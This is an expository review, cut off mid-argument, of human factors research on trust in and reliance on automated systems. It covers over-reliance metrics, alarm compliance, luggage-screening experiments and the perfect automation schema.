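# Why people react differently to errors by automated systems, and how trust relates to reliance

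## Trust, reliance and the steps between an error and a change in behaviour

Trust in automation is a person's attitude toward a machine that does part of a task for them. The machine may be an autopilot, a scanner that marks suspicious luggage or a chatbot that drafts a letter. Most of the research is in human factors psychology, which studies how people work with technical systems. Li, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Developing trustworthy artificial intelligence*, trace the growth of research on trust in automation from the 1980s, when it dealt mainly with the military, aviation, banking and factories, to current work on artificial intelligence.

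People sometimes rely on automation too much and sometimes too little. The cruise ship Royal Majesty drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground after its automated navigation system malfunctioned and the crew failed to step in. Operators in paper mills rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of the field, opens with cases like these. A visible error often makes people more careful, but two people who watch the same system make the same mistake can form quite different views of it, and one of them may go on using it exactly as before.

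### Trust as an attitude, dependence as a behaviour

Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. The agent can be a human or a machine. Trust in a machine arises only when the person could lose something if it fails. Dependence is the behaviour of using the system or acting on its recommendation. Lee and See and most later authors call this reliance, which in this broad sense means the same as dependence.

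Other researchers had defined trust as a willingness to make oneself vulnerable to another party, or even as the state of being vulnerable. Lee and See object on practical grounds, because whether a person hands a task to a machine also depends on how busy they are and how good they think they are at the task. A researcher who counts handing over the task as trust cannot separate the effect of trust from these other influences.

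Their remedy is a scheme from the social psychologists Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour. For example, an operator in a dairy plant has seen an automatic pump controller keep the flow steady for a week (belief). She feels she can count on it (trust), so she intends to leave it on during the next run (intention), and she does so (dependence).

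Trust "guides, but does not completely determine" reliance, in Lee and See's words, because other factors affect the later steps in this chain. Workload, perceived risk, self-confidence and the effort of switching the system on also help shape the intention to use it. A lack of time or a wrong setting can then prevent someone from acting on that intention. The dairy operator may trust the controller and intend to use it, but not have the few seconds she needs to engage it.

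Among these influences, Lee and See single out self-confidence. Operators who were confident in their own skill and doubted the machine tended to use manual control, while those with little self-confidence tended to use the automatic controller. In a study of a car navigation aid, the system's errors reduced trust and reliance more among drivers in a familiar city than in an unfamiliar one. People react differently to errors partly because some, like drivers who know the streets, can rely on their own knowledge instead.

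Reliance also affects trust, because people mostly learn how good a system is by using it. Someone who starts out slightly more trusting switches the system on, sees it work and trusts it more, while someone slightly less trusting works by hand, sees little of what the system can do and has no reason to change their mind. Lee and See suggest that this feedback may explain some of the large differences between individuals in experiments. The feedback will be weaker when people can judge a system without relying on it. For example, a person can ignore a display that highlights targets and still see whether it highlights the right ones, but they can see how well a pump controller works only while it is running the pump.

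### Overtrust and over-reliance

Calibration is the match between a person's trust and the system's actual reliability. Lee and See call trust that exceeds the system's capabilities "overtrust" and trust that falls short of them "distrust". Many writers also use "overtrust" for behaviour, so a narrower term is useful. Attitudinal overtrust is reported trust, or a belief in the system's reliability, that goes beyond what its performance warrants, whether or not the person uses the system.

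Over-reliance means following the system when it is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting it when it is right. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, use the terms in this way in a review of 22 studies of people making decisions with AI advice. They took up the subject because recent experiments suggested that trust ratings do not reveal whether people depend on a system appropriately. As rates, the two errors look like this:

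Over-reliance = wrong recommendations accepted ÷ all wrong recommendations

Under-reliance = correct recommendations rejected ÷ all correct recommendations

Suppose an aid recommends one of two possible answers in each of 100 cases and is right in 80. Two operators work with it, and both rate their trust in it at 80 out of 100. Because each case has only two answers, an operator who rejects a wrong recommendation picks the right one.

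| | Operator A | Operator B |
|---|---|---|
| Trust rating | 80 | 80 |
| Correct recommendations accepted | 76 of 80 | 48 of 80 |
| Wrong recommendations accepted | 18 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Over-reliance | 90% | 30% |
| Under-reliance | 5% | 40% |
| Cases decided correctly | 76 + 2 = 78 | 48 + 14 = 62 |

If a rating of 80 means an operator believes the aid is right 80% of the time, both operators are perfectly calibrated and neither shows attitudinal overtrust. Yet despite their identical ratings, operator A follows 90% of the aid's wrong advice and operator B rejects 40% of its correct advice.

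Operator B distinguishes correct recommendations from wrong ones better than A does. B accepts 60% of correct recommendations and 30% of wrong ones, while A accepts 95% and 90%. Raees and Papangelis cite a definition of appropriate reliance as the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and to act on the difference, and B has more of that ability. B still gets 16 fewer cases right than A. Correct recommendations outnumber wrong ones by four to one, so rejecting advice is usually a mistake. A person who accepted every recommendation would get 80 cases right. Compared with that person, B gains 14 cases by rejecting wrong advice and loses 32 by rejecting correct advice, while A gains 2 and loses 4.

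So if all mistakes do equal harm, neither operator improves on accepting every recommendation, and a low rate of over-reliance does not show that an operator is working well. Operator B becomes the better choice if following a wrong recommendation does more than about two and a third times as much harm as rejecting a correct one. That could easily be the case in luggage screening or medicine.

### Reliance and compliance in alarm tasks

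An alarm system gives advice even while it is silent, so researchers on alarms need separate terms for how people respond to alerts and to silence. Meyer (2004), in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*, defines compliance as acting as the system advises when it raises an alert, and reliance as taking no action while the system reports that all is well. This narrow sense of reliance applies only to this discussion of alarms. Meyer's earlier experiment, reported in *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (2001), had already pointed to such a distinction.

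False alarms reduce the chance that an alert means danger (the positive predictive value), while misses reduce the chance that silence means safety (the negative predictive value). A perfectly rational user would therefore let false alarms affect only compliance, and misses only reliance.

Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler (2012), in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance*, tested whether people behave this way. Sixty students looked at blurred images, each showing nine digits for two seconds, and had to decide whether a 3 was among them. In two of the four blocks of trials, a red light ("threat") or a green light ("no threat") came on before each image. The red lights were correct 75% of the time for one group and 95% for another, and the green lights were correct 90% of the time for both. For two other groups, the red lights were correct 90% of the time and the green lights either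 75% or 95%. After every trial, the students learned whether they had been right.

The researchers measured the two responses by estimating how much evidence a student needed before clicking "threat". Compliance was how far a red light lowered this threshold from the student's threshold in blocks without lights, and reliance was how far a green light raised it.

The accuracy of the green lights had no detectable effect on compliance, but the accuracy of the red lights clearly affected reliance. When a quarter of the red lights were false alarms, the students did not use the green lights at all, even though nine in ten green lights were correct and the false alarms logically had no bearing on them. Earlier experiments had found a similar asymmetry, and one explanation was that people notice false alarms more easily than misses. That explanation fits badly here because the students saw a light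 and received feedback on every trial. Wiczorek and colleagues suggest instead that people may fear causing a miss more than causing a false alarm, so any loss of confidence makes them stop treating the absence of an alarm as a sign of safety. Each comparison included only 30 students, so the lack of an effect on compliance is less certain than the effect on reliance.

The students would also have done better by simply obeying the lights, much as operator B would have done better by accepting everything. Wiczorek and colleagues interpret this as too little trust. They describe compliance and reliance as two types of trust, but both are forms of dependence. The experiment measured button presses and did not ask the students how much they trusted the lights.

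### Dispositional, situational and learned trust

People form some of their trust in a system before they see it do anything. Hoff and Bashir (2015), in a review also titled *Trust in automation*, sorted the findings of 127 studies into three layers of trust, and much of the later literature uses their terms.

Dispositional trust, also called the propensity to trust, is a person's lasting tendency to trust machines, whatever the machine or situation. Goroza and Miller (2025) list the four sources of variation that Hoff and Bashir identified: culture, age, gender and personality. Situational trust depends on the circumstances. According to *Collaborative human-AI trust (CHAI-T)* (2024), these include the difficulty of the task, the workload and the risk, as well as passing states of the person such as mood and self-confidence. Learned trust comes from experience. *Trust Calibration in IDEs*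 (2024), a work on programming assistants, explains that Hoff and Bashir divide it into initial learned trust, which comes from what a person knows before using the system, such as the brand's reputation, and dynamic learned trust, which changes during use.

All of these may apply to a luggage screener at once. She tends to trust machines, has a long queue, has heard good things about this make of scanner, and has just seen it miss a knife. The missed knife directly affects her dynamic learned trust. The other factors affect how much she trusted the scanner beforehand and how she interprets the miss.

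Gibson, Alarcon and colleagues (2020), in *Do you still trust me?*, summarise earlier research showing that a person's disposition to trust matters most before they have used a system and less after long exposure. Their experiment suggests that it can still matter after something goes wrong. Forty-nine students lent money over six rounds to a partner who ran a virtual maze, either a human or a small humanoid robot. The partner repaid what it had promised in the first three rounds, but less than that in the fourth and fifth. Trust rose by about 0.27 scale points a round while the partner kept its promises and fell by about 1.06 points after the first breach. Dispositional trust helped to predict how an individual's trust changed. However, a broken promise is not quite the same as a technical error, and the scales measured trust in other people rather than in machines.

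People with a trusting disposition can be good at noticing automation failures, so the disposition should not be equated with gullibility. Lee and See report a 1993 experiment in which people who scored high on a scale of complacency toward automation detected 53.4% of its failures when its reliability stayed constant, while low scorers detected only 18.7%. They tentatively suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to what a system can do.

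### How researchers measure trust and dependence

Researchers mostly measure trust by asking participants about it. A common questionnaire is the Trust in Automated Systems scale, which Jian and colleagues published in 2000. Gibson and colleagues adapted eleven of its items, such as "The runner is dependable", and gave them to the students after every round. Repeating a questionnaire that often would take too long in experiments with dozens or hundreds of trials, so participants often give a single rating after each trial instead. One questionnaire at the end takes even less time, but it measures only what *Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics* (2024) calls snapshot trust, so it can miss a sharp fall in trust followed by a recovery. Some laboratories also record skin conductance or brain activity, which Li and colleagues note can track changes in real time.

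Researchers use several measures of dependence, which do not all capture the same thing. Agreement is the share of cases in which a person's decision matches the recommendation. It is easy to count but tends to overstate dependence, because the person might have reached the same answer alone. Switching avoids this problem by counting how often participants who have already given an answer change it to match the recommendation. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used a sequence of decisions like this. Delegation is handing the whole task to the system, as the dairy operator does with her pump. Checking is how often a person looks at the raw information behind a recommendation, with less checking meaning more dependence.

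An experiment's findings can depend on what it measures. Someone who has just seen a system make an error may accept its next recommendation as before, but check the evidence first. Researchers would miss this change if they counted only how often people agree with the system, and not how often they check.

### Four steps at which an error can lose its effect

An observed error, a false alarm, a low confidence display and a warning are all negative cues, that is, signs that the system is or may be wrong. Lee and See's chain from belief to behaviour suggests four places where such a cue can come to nothing:

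1. The person does not notice it.
2. The person notices it but explains it away.
3. The person accepts that the system failed, and trusts it as much as before.
4. The person trusts the system less, and goes on using it in the same way.

These steps are a way to organise cases, not an established theory. The boundaries between some of them are unclear, and one person can go through several in an afternoon.

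Inattention is the simplest of the four. Lee and See describe experiments in which people who monitored highly reliable automation while doing other tasks missed many of its failures, while people who only monitored it caught almost all of them. The result for people doing other tasks held when the researchers used experienced pilots and made the failures rarer. Trust contributes to inattention because people tend to check a trusted system less often. They then see fewer of its faults, and their trust may keep growing while the faults continue.

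People explain an error away when they attribute it to something that has no bearing on the system's general reliability, such as bad weather, a typing mistake or a known quirk. They may be right to do so. In the studies that Lee and See review, a large but constant error damaged trust less than a small fault with unpredictable results, and people kept relying on faulty automation if they knew about the fault beforehand. When one automatic controller failed, operators lost trust in that controller but not in similar ones that worked independently. Explaining errors away becomes a problem when the explanation is false or is applied to every error the system makes.

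The third step is harder to observe. Lee and See note from several experiments that a change in a system's performance alters some people's trust a good deal and other people's hardly at all. One possible reason is that trust can rest on more than a record of success. A person may also understand how the system works or have confidence in the purpose its designers built it for, and trust that rests on several of these is more stable. By contrast, people who expect near-perfection from machines, a belief known as the perfect automation schema, may give up on a system once it makes an error. A researcher cannot tell from the outside whether a person has explained an error away or whether the error has simply left their trust intact, so the researcher has to ask what the person thought had happened.

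At the last step, trust falls, but the person keeps relying on the system because they have no better option or no time to use one. An operator under very high workload is likely to rely on an automated assistant even without trusting it, according to *Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels* (2022). Low confidence in their own ability can also lead people to rely on a system they don't trust. Raees and Papangelis also mention people who have to rely on a system in which they have little trust. A study that records only behaviour would count such people as unaffected by the error, while one that records only trust would count them as having learned from it. To identify them, researchers need to measure both trust and behaviour in the same people, before and after the error.

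## Luggage screening: how earlier attitudes affect the reading of errors

In laboratory studies of trust in automation, participants often look at X-ray images of luggage and decide whether each bag contains a weapon. An automatic aid gives them advice that is sometimes wrong. The task needs little explanation because most people know it from airports, and the experimenter can set how often the aid fails. Several research groups have used it to test whether people's existing attitudes toward a machine affect how they interpret its errors.

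In one version of the task, built for the master's thesis *The Effects of Person and Machine Characteristics on Operator Use and Monitoring* (Drzakowski, 2005), students had 20 minutes to screen as many bags as they could for guns and knives. Three in ten bags held a weapon. For each bag, students chose "search" or "clear", with or without a recommendation from an "Automatic Weapons Detector". They earned 100 points for finding a weapon and lost 100 for missing one. They also earned 25 points for clearing a harmless bag, lost 25 for searching one, and lost 10 for every minute that passed. The best scorer in each condition won $50.

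Some of an aid's errors are much easier to see than others. If it clears a bag with a pistol lying flat in the middle, anyone can see the mistake. But if it flags a tangle of cables with a dark shape behind it, a screener who clears the bag may never learn whether the aid was right. Merritt, Shirase and Foster (2019), in *Assessment of vigilance performance and/or Reliance on Automated Decision Aids*, published a set of 150 X-ray images for this kind of research after measuring their difficulty on 990 adults recruited online. With images of known difficulty, researchers can choose how noticeable the aid's errors will be.

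Earlier attitudes have more influence in the second case because the screener has no evidence that would correct a wrong interpretation. Someone who likes machines can assume that the aid spotted something in the cables, while a sceptic dismisses the same alert as another false alarm.

### Attitudes measured by questionnaire and by reaction time

The simplest way to find out how someone feels about machines is to ask. *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*, a validation of a widely used trust questionnaire, includes a six-item scale that measures explicit propensity to trust. People rate statements such as "My tendency to trust machines is high" from 1 to 7. Merritt, Heimbaugh and colleagues (2013), in *I Trust It, but I Don't Know Why*, also examined implicit attitudes toward automation and reported their effects on trust in an automated system. The title refers to the idea that people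 may trust or distrust an aid partly because of associations they would not or could not give as reasons.

Researchers usually measure such associations with the implicit association test, which *Best research practices for using the Implicit Association Test* (Greenwald, Brendl and colleagues, 2021) describes as a measure of association strength. The person sorts words or pictures into categories as fast as possible, using only two keys. In a test about automation, the left key might first be for machines and pleasant words, and the right key for people and unpleasant words. Later, machines share a key with unpleasant words instead. Sorting is easier when the person already associates the two categories that share a key, so someone who associates machines with pleasant things will be faster in the first arrangement.

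The score is the difference between the average response times in the two arrangements, divided by the standard deviation of the person's response times. A screener might average 700 milliseconds when machines share a key with pleasant words and 820 when they share one with unpleasant words. If the standard deviation of her response times is 240 milliseconds, her score is 120 ÷ 240 = 0.5 in favour of machines. The division keeps people who are generally slow or erratic from getting extreme scores.

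A score from a test that compares two categories is hard to interpret on its own. *Do You Know if You Trust a Robot?* used such a test and found reservations about trusting a robot over a human. That score can come from a dislike of robots or from an ordinary liking for people. In the same experiment, the trust participants reported on questionnaires varied with the robot's reliability.

"Implicit" also has more than one meaning. Replication Index's *Implicit Bias ≠ Unconscious Bias* (2022), a critique of research on prejudice, points out that some writers use it for things people do without intending to and others for thoughts that come to mind automatically. Neither meaning implies that people are unaware of the attitude, so a screener whose score shows a quick association between machines and trouble may know that she dislikes machines.

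Some evidence suggests that implicit and explicit measures capture different things. Koch (2017), in *Implicit Vs Explicit Measures of Trust in Human Robot Interaction*, gave both to 53 people and found a weak negative relationship between their implicit and explicit attitudes toward robots. A sample of that size cannot reliably distinguish a weak relationship from none, so the safest reading is that the questionnaire answers did little to predict the reaction times. *Dissociation Between Users' Explicit and Implicit Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence* (2022) extends the comparison to AI. *Testing Implicit Attitudes Toward Prospective Military Reconnaissance Robots* (2025) adapts the implicit test for soldiers, on the grounds that most research on whether they accept robots relies on self-report alone.

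None of this shows that implicit attitudes change what a person does, since Merritt and colleagues were concerned with trust.

### Blaming the aid or blaming the bag

Pop, Shrewsbury and Durso (2015), in *Individual Differences in the Calibration of Trust in Automation*, found that people who expected automation to be trustworthy were more sensitive to changes in an aid's reliability, both when it improved and when it got worse. Their high expectations did not seem to make them overlook its failures. The 225 participants searched 200 X-ray images with an aid whose reliability varied. The study measured how trustworthy each participant expected automation to be, how much they trusted this aid, and how reliable they thought it was.

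This agrees with the 1993 experiment that Lee and See describe, in which people with a trusting attitude toward automation noticed more of its failures. Expecting automation to be trustworthy differs from believing that it must be nearly perfect, which researchers measure with a separate scale of high expectations.

Pop and colleagues traced the difference to causal attribution, meaning what people believe caused an error. In an earlier thesis with the same title and a very similar experiment on 176 people, Pop (2013) had concluded that participants with high expectations blamed errors on the situation rather than on the aid. In the later article, the researchers manipulated what participants believed caused the errors, and the difference between people with high and low expectations disappeared. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because the researchers changed the attributions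 directly. However, the two works are so similar that they should probably not count as independent confirmations.

Blaming the situation for an automation error can make people more sensitive to failure. McBride, Rogers and Fisk (2013), in *Understanding human management of automation errors*, divide the handling of an error into detecting it, understanding it and correcting it. Deciding what caused the error is part of understanding it, and someone with a good external explanation knows when to expect the next one.

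Suppose a hypothetical screening aid is right about 95% of tidy bags and 55% of cluttered ones. On an ordinary day, four bags in five are tidy, so the aid is right 87% of the time. Before a holiday, half the bags are cluttered, and its overall reliability drops to 75%. A screener who thinks only that the aid is sometimes wrong has one impression of it for all bags, and she has to see many errors before she revises it. A colleague who attributes the errors to clutter expects more of them as soon as the overstuffed suitcases arrive. He knows which bags to check himself and has no reason to stop trusting the aid with the tidy ones.

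A screener who explains an error by saying "That was a strange bag" is also blaming the situation. He can say this about every error the aid makes, so his trust can survive any number of misses. The explanation is an excuse unless he could pick out the next strange bag before the aid gets it wrong.

In the experiment by Pop and colleagues, participants with high expectations reacted more than the others when the aid got worse. They cannot mainly have been excusing its errors, because people who excuse every failure should hardly react to such a change. The researchers conclude that attributing errors to causes outside the automation helps people understand where it is more and less reliable, and may lead to more appropriate trust.

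The "may" is warranted because sensitivity to changes in reliability is different from accuracy. If an aid's reliability drops from 90% to 70%, one screener's estimate might fall from 98% to 78% and another's from 76% to 70%. The first screener has followed the change exactly but still overrates the aid by eight points, while the second has barely adjusted and is now right. The difference between the groups may also have disappeared because sceptics became as responsive as optimists, or because optimists became as unresponsive as sceptics. Only the first would be a reason to train screeners to look for external causes.

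### Deciding to use the aid and deciding to overrule it

Drzakowski recorded what people did as well as how much they said they trusted the aid, and she separated two decisions that other studies often treat as one. A screener first decides whether to use the aid. Screeners who use it then decide whether to check its recommendation or simply accept it. Trust could help by getting people to use a good aid, but it could also make them careless about checking its recommendations.

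The 253 students in the experiment worked with either a good or a poor detector. The good one was right 85% of the time, never broke down and showed its progress in three stages as it scanned. The poor one was right 65% of the time, gave an error message on about a quarter of the bags and displayed only the word "scanning". Drzakowski told the students in advance what kind of detector they were getting. They rated their trust in it after watching it work for a minute, and again at the end.

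At first, the students could choose whether to turn on the detector, and most seldom did; eighteen never used it. The scan took five seconds, which may have deterred some students who had no objection to the detector but were under time pressure. Drzakowski therefore ran the second half of the study with a detector that came on automatically for every bag. This left 129 students whose decisions to use the detector she could study, and 124 whose responses to its advice she could study.

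For these 124 students, she calculated how often they disagreed with the detector and what share of its wrong recommendations they overruled. Over-reliance is the remaining share, so a student who overruled 30% of the wrong recommendations had an over-reliance rate of 70%. The table gives standardised regression coefficients, which show how many standard deviations each behaviour changed with a one-standard-deviation increase in trust, holding constant the students' confidence in their own skill. Asterisks mark statistically significant results.

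| | Used the detector | Disagreed with it | Overruled its wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust before the task | 0.32* | −0.12 | −0.15 |
| Trust after the task | 0.39* | −0.54* | −0.36* |

Students who trusted the detector more used it more, whether Drzakowski measured their trust before or after the task. With overruling, the timing makes all the difference. Trust at the end went with accepting more of the detector's mistakes, but trust at the beginning did not reliably predict this. (The abstract of the thesis describes trust as having a positive effect on monitoring, but in the regressions higher trust went with less of it.)

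One possible reason is that trust grew during the task in some students and made them careless. Another is that students who were bad at spotting the detector's mistakes finished with a higher opinion of it, in which case the missed errors led to the trust rather than the other way around. A rating taken at the end cannot separate these explanations, but the weak result for trust at the beginning gives some reason to suspect the second.

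Part of the link between low trust and overruling may also simply reflect sensible responses to the poorer of the two detectors. Under the scoring rules, students scored 200 points less for missing a weapon than for finding it, and 50 points less for searching a harmless bag than for clearing it. Searching was therefore the better choice whenever a bag had more than a 20% chance of holding a weapon. If the detectors were equally accurate on dangerous and harmless bags, a bag cleared by the good detector had a 7% chance of holding a weapon, and one cleared by the poor detector had a 19% chance. Students with the poor detector lost almost nothing by searching bags it had cleared, so even a slight suspicion justified a search. They also had good reason to rate their trust low.

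Drzakowski tried to change the students' confidence in their own skill by telling them, falsely, that they had got 90% or 45% of the practice bags right. This changed their confidence modestly, and confidence had no detectable effect on their use or overruling of the detector. That contrasts with the strong role that Lee and See give to self-confidence. Liking the detector correlated more strongly with using it (0.61) than anything else she measured did. But she asked about liking after the task, so students may have used the detector because they liked it, or come to like it by using it. Liking also overlapped so much with trust (a correlation of 0.74) that trust no longer predicted use once she included both. She tried to change liking directly by calling the detector "your automated assistant" for some of the students, but this made no measurable difference.

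### When a person and a machine disagree

An aid's error is easier to notice when somebody else contradicts it. In *Attitudinal predictors of relative reliance on human vs. automated advisors*, Merritt, Sinha and colleagues gave participants in an X-ray screening task simultaneous advice from an automated aid and from what they believed was another person. Whenever the two advisers disagreed, participants had reason to doubt both but could not tell from the disagreement which one was wrong.

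Many participants responded by making little use of either adviser. Among those who did rely on advice, people who liked the automation better than the human relied more on the automation during the first half of the task. In the second half, neither relative liking nor relative trust was significantly related to whose advice they followed. The researchers suggest that reliance may work differently when people have two advisers. Participants may also have seen enough of the advisers by then to judge them on their record, or these attitudes may still have had an influence that had become too small to detect.

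Whether people prefer a human or an automated adviser also depends partly on circumstances. Pearson and colleagues (2016) asked 126 participants to choose the safest route for a military convoy while an automated tool and a human gave them conflicting recommendations. Trust in the automation fell as workload rose, and trust in the human rose with perceived risk. The same person might therefore side with the tool when workload and perceived risk are low, but with the human when they are high.

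People often ignore advice even when they have only one adviser and it is very good. *Measuring the efficiency of automation aided performance* reports three luggage-screening experiments with an aid that was right 93% of the time. Participants' performance was closest to that predicted by the least efficient strategy the researchers considered. People thus differ in their attitudes to aids, but they also generally tend to get less out of an aid than it offers.

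### Favourable attitudes and fixed attitudes

A person can think well of machines in general and still be quick to change their mind about a particular one. *Not all trust is created equal* (Merritt and Ilgen, 2008) separates the general attitude, dispositional trust, from history-based trust in a particular machine, which corresponds to what Hoff and Bashir later called dynamic learned trust.

In Drzakowski's data, students' general disposition to trust automation stopped predicting their trust in the detector within 20 minutes. She measured the disposition with a questionnaire on "complacency potential", which asks, for instance, whether people are more comfortable with a cash machine than with a bank teller. Before the task, students with higher scores trusted the detector slightly more. The correlation was 0.23, so the scores accounted for about 5% of the differences in trust. After the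 task, the scores had no significant relationship with trust. They were also unrelated to how many of the detector's mistakes the students overruled (a correlation of −0.06). The questionnaire's reliability was only 0.65, where 1 is perfect, but correcting for that would change the last correlation only to about −0.07.

Other researchers have found that the influence of disposition lasts longer. *More Than a Feeling*, a study of trust in a service robot, cites several studies in which people with a higher propensity to trust automation also trusted a particular system more, both at first and after using it. These findings may be compatible if disposition affects the first impression and the first impression affects later trust. If so, the influence of disposition should last longest where people get little evidence about a system's performance and fade quickly where they get a lot, as Drzakowski's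 students did when they saw their points add up on the screen as they worked.

Behaviour can follow the same course. In *Understanding Technology Acceptance*, Mayer, Rogers and Fisk (2009) gave younger and older adults different descriptions of an automated alerting system, then had them use it to run a simulated warehouse. Subtle differences in the wording changed what people expected, and people with different expectations depended on the system to different degrees. These effects lasted through some failures and successes, then faded as people gained experience. After that, participants were guided mostly by the errors the system made when it raised an alert. Similarly, in the experiment with red and green lights by Wiczorek and colleagues, false alarms affected how people responded even when there was no alarm. Older adults in the warehouse study complied with the system and relied on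 it somewhat more than younger ones, but the pattern was much the same in both groups.

Expectations that an experimenter sets with a few sentences are probably easier to change than a view of machines that someone has held for years. The warehouse study is still useful because it measured dependence directly, while much of the evidence on attitudes covers only trust. Hass (2019) found in *Can I Get a Second Opinion?* that participants' characteristics predicted how much they trusted an automated aid in a medical screening task but did not significantly predict whether they used it.

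It is also unknown whether professionals would respond like the students in Drzakowski's experiment. She thought working screeners might be more motivated, since they identify with the job and have more at stake than a single $50 prize. They also know from long practice what a difficult bag looks like. If attributing the aid's errors to the bag helps only when screeners can recognise the kind of bag on which the aid fails, experienced screeners should benefit more than students new to X-ray images. *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage* (Chavaillaz, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2019) has since compared how experts and novices operated and trusted an adjustable aid for this task. A test of the attribution account would need the same comparison, with screeners stating what they think caused each error before they see the next bag.

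## All-or-none beliefs and the loss of trust after an error

In *Individual Differences in the Calibration of Trust in Automation*, people who expected automation to be trustworthy adjusted their trust more when an aid's reliability changed, which looks like an advantage. According to an older hypothesis, people with high expectations also react strongly to errors, but their reaction is excessive.

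Mary Dzindolet and her colleagues developed this hypothesis in the early 2000s. Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues (2003) began *The role of trust in automation reliance* by observing that a rapid increase in automation had not brought a matching improvement in performance. According to the hypothesis, people expect automation to be nearly perfect. An error contradicts this expectation, so people notice and remember it, and lose more trust in the machine than they would in a human who made the same error. Researchers call this expectation the perfect automation schema. A schema is a set of beliefs that people bring to a whole category of things.

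*Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Langer, König and colleagues, 2022) summarises an explanation that Madhavan and Wiegmann proposed in 2007 for why people might judge a machine more harshly than a person. People see humans as adaptable and expect them to make mistakes, but they see a machine as something built for one purpose that always behaves in the same way. A clerk who types a wrong figure may be more careful after a reminder, but a program that produces one will do it again whenever the same conditions arise, unless someone changes the program. A machine's error can therefore be a better guide to its future performance than a person's error is to theirs, so someone who loses more trust in the machine is not necessarily being unfair.

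Research on forecasting and advice describes a similar idea called "algorithm aversion". *The Psychology of Learning from Machines* (2026) describes this as the tendency to lose confidence in algorithms faster than in humans after seeing both make the same mistakes. It also cites experiments by Skitka and colleagues in which people who used a very reliable but imperfect aid followed its incorrect advice almost every time, though some may not have realised the advice was wrong. If everyone held all-or-none beliefs equally strongly, those beliefs could not explain why some people abandon a system after an error and others keep using it. For more than a decade, researchers had no way to measure differences in how strongly people held them.

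### A questionnaire with two scales

Huber, Lee and colleagues (2015), in *Measuring Individual Differences in the Perfect Automation Schema*, built the first questionnaire for the schema. (Stephanie Merritt, who also worked on several of the studies of implicit attitudes and luggage screening, was one of the authors, and later papers usually cite the questionnaire under her name.) The researchers thought the schema had two parts, and they wrote a scale for each. Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues (2019), in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, quote a sample item from both:

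- High expectations: "Automated systems can always be counted on to make accurate decisions."
- All-or-none thinking: "If an automated system makes an error, then it is broken."

People rate each statement in the questionnaire from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). In two studies, Huber and colleagues had participants complete it, work with imperfect automated aids and report how much they trusted the aids. Participants who scored higher on all-or-none thinking lost more trust after the aids made errors. High expectations were not significantly associated with the loss of trust.

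The scales for high expectations of automation and all-or-none thinking were also weakly correlated, at 0.05 in one study and 0.38 in the other. Huber and colleagues concluded that the scales probably measure two separate things, and that all-or-none thinking is the better measure of the schema.

This changes the explanation as well as the measure. Under the original hypothesis, trust falls because people are disappointed. Someone who expected an aid to be right 99% of the time and finds it right 80% of the time is more disappointed than someone who expected 75%. If disappointment were the main cause, high expectations should have predicted the loss of trust. All-or-none thinking points to a different process, in which people sort machines into those that work and those that don't, and a single error can move an aid from the first group to the second.

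A person can hold all-or-none beliefs about machines without having high expectations of them. Someone who has had trouble with office printers for years may have a low opinion of machines and still conclude from one paper jam that a printer is broken. Another person may expect a navigation system to be right almost always and treat one wrong turn as a rare exception.

The all-or-none item is close to the outcome it predicts, so the result needs some caution. Someone who agrees that a system is broken if it makes an error has more or less said that they will trust it less after an error, so the scale may describe the reaction without explaining it. The result is still informative, because people's answers about automation in general predicted how they reacted to a particular aid. High expectations may also have had a modest effect that went undetected, since a significant result for one scale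 and a non-significant result for the other do not by themselves show that the scales differ in their effects.

### Problems with the scales

When Merritt and colleagues used the questionnaire again with 475 people recruited online, it performed worse than before. They measured internal consistency, which indicates how closely people's answers to the items on one scale go together, with 1 as the maximum. It was 0.69 for high expectations and 0.64 for all-or-none thinking, which they judged inadequate. The correlation between the scales, at 0.60, was also much higher than in the earlier samples. (This figure and the two earlier ones are estimates for the underlying attitudes, and allow for inconsistency in the answers. The ordinary correlation between people's scores in the new sample was 0.38.)

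The relationship between the two beliefs ranged from almost nonexistent to fairly strong across the three samples. The stronger it is, the harder it is to tell which belief predicts a loss of trust after an error. If the beliefs overlap as much as they did among the 475 online respondents, people who think in all-or-none terms mostly also have high expectations, and researchers need a larger sample to separate the two effects.

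In the online sample, people with high expectations tended to have a higher propensity to trust machines (a correlation of 0.35), while all-or-none thinking was unrelated to that propensity (−0.04). So high expectations are partly a favourable attitude toward machines, like the one that came up in the luggage-screening studies. All-or-none thinking is a belief about what an error means, and is neither favourable nor unfavourable toward machines.

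Gibson, Capiola and colleagues rewrote the 2015 questionnaire because it had shown poor internal consistency. They describe the schema as high initial expectations combined with low forgiveness after a failure. Their scales were more consistent, but predicted people's judgements of trustworthiness, intention to rely on a system and willingness to endorse its use only about as well as the original scales did. This suggests that inconsistent answers were not the main problem with the original questionnaire's predictions. All three outcomes are self-reported, and none measures dependence.

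Alarcon (2021) also studied how trust in human and robot partners changes after a failure, in *Automation Biases in Human-Robot Trust Interactions*, a report for the US Air Force Research Laboratory. The partners broke participants' trust in different ways, and participants rated the partners' ability, integrity and benevolence (whether a partner had the participant's interests at heart). The perfect automation schema predicted how ratings of benevolence changed after a breach. This supports a link between the schema and the loss of trust, but the result is surprising because a belief that machines perform flawlessly would seem more likely to affect how people judge a robot's ability than its benevolence.

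### The level of trust and the change in trust

In three other studies that used the 2015 scales, people with higher expectations of automation reported more trust, but all-or-none thinking did not have this relationship with trust. These findings seem at first to contradict the result about errors. Two of the studies used a simulator for human-robot interaction, and the third asked F-16 pilots about the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, a safety system in their aircraft.

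The apparent contradiction comes from comparing two different outcomes. Huber and colleagues measured how far trust fell after errors, whereas the simulator and pilot studies measured how much trust people had. A belief can affect one without affecting the other, as four hypothetical users of the same aid show. Suppose high expectations add 20 points to a person's initial trust, and all-or-none thinking adds 20 points to the loss of trust after an error.

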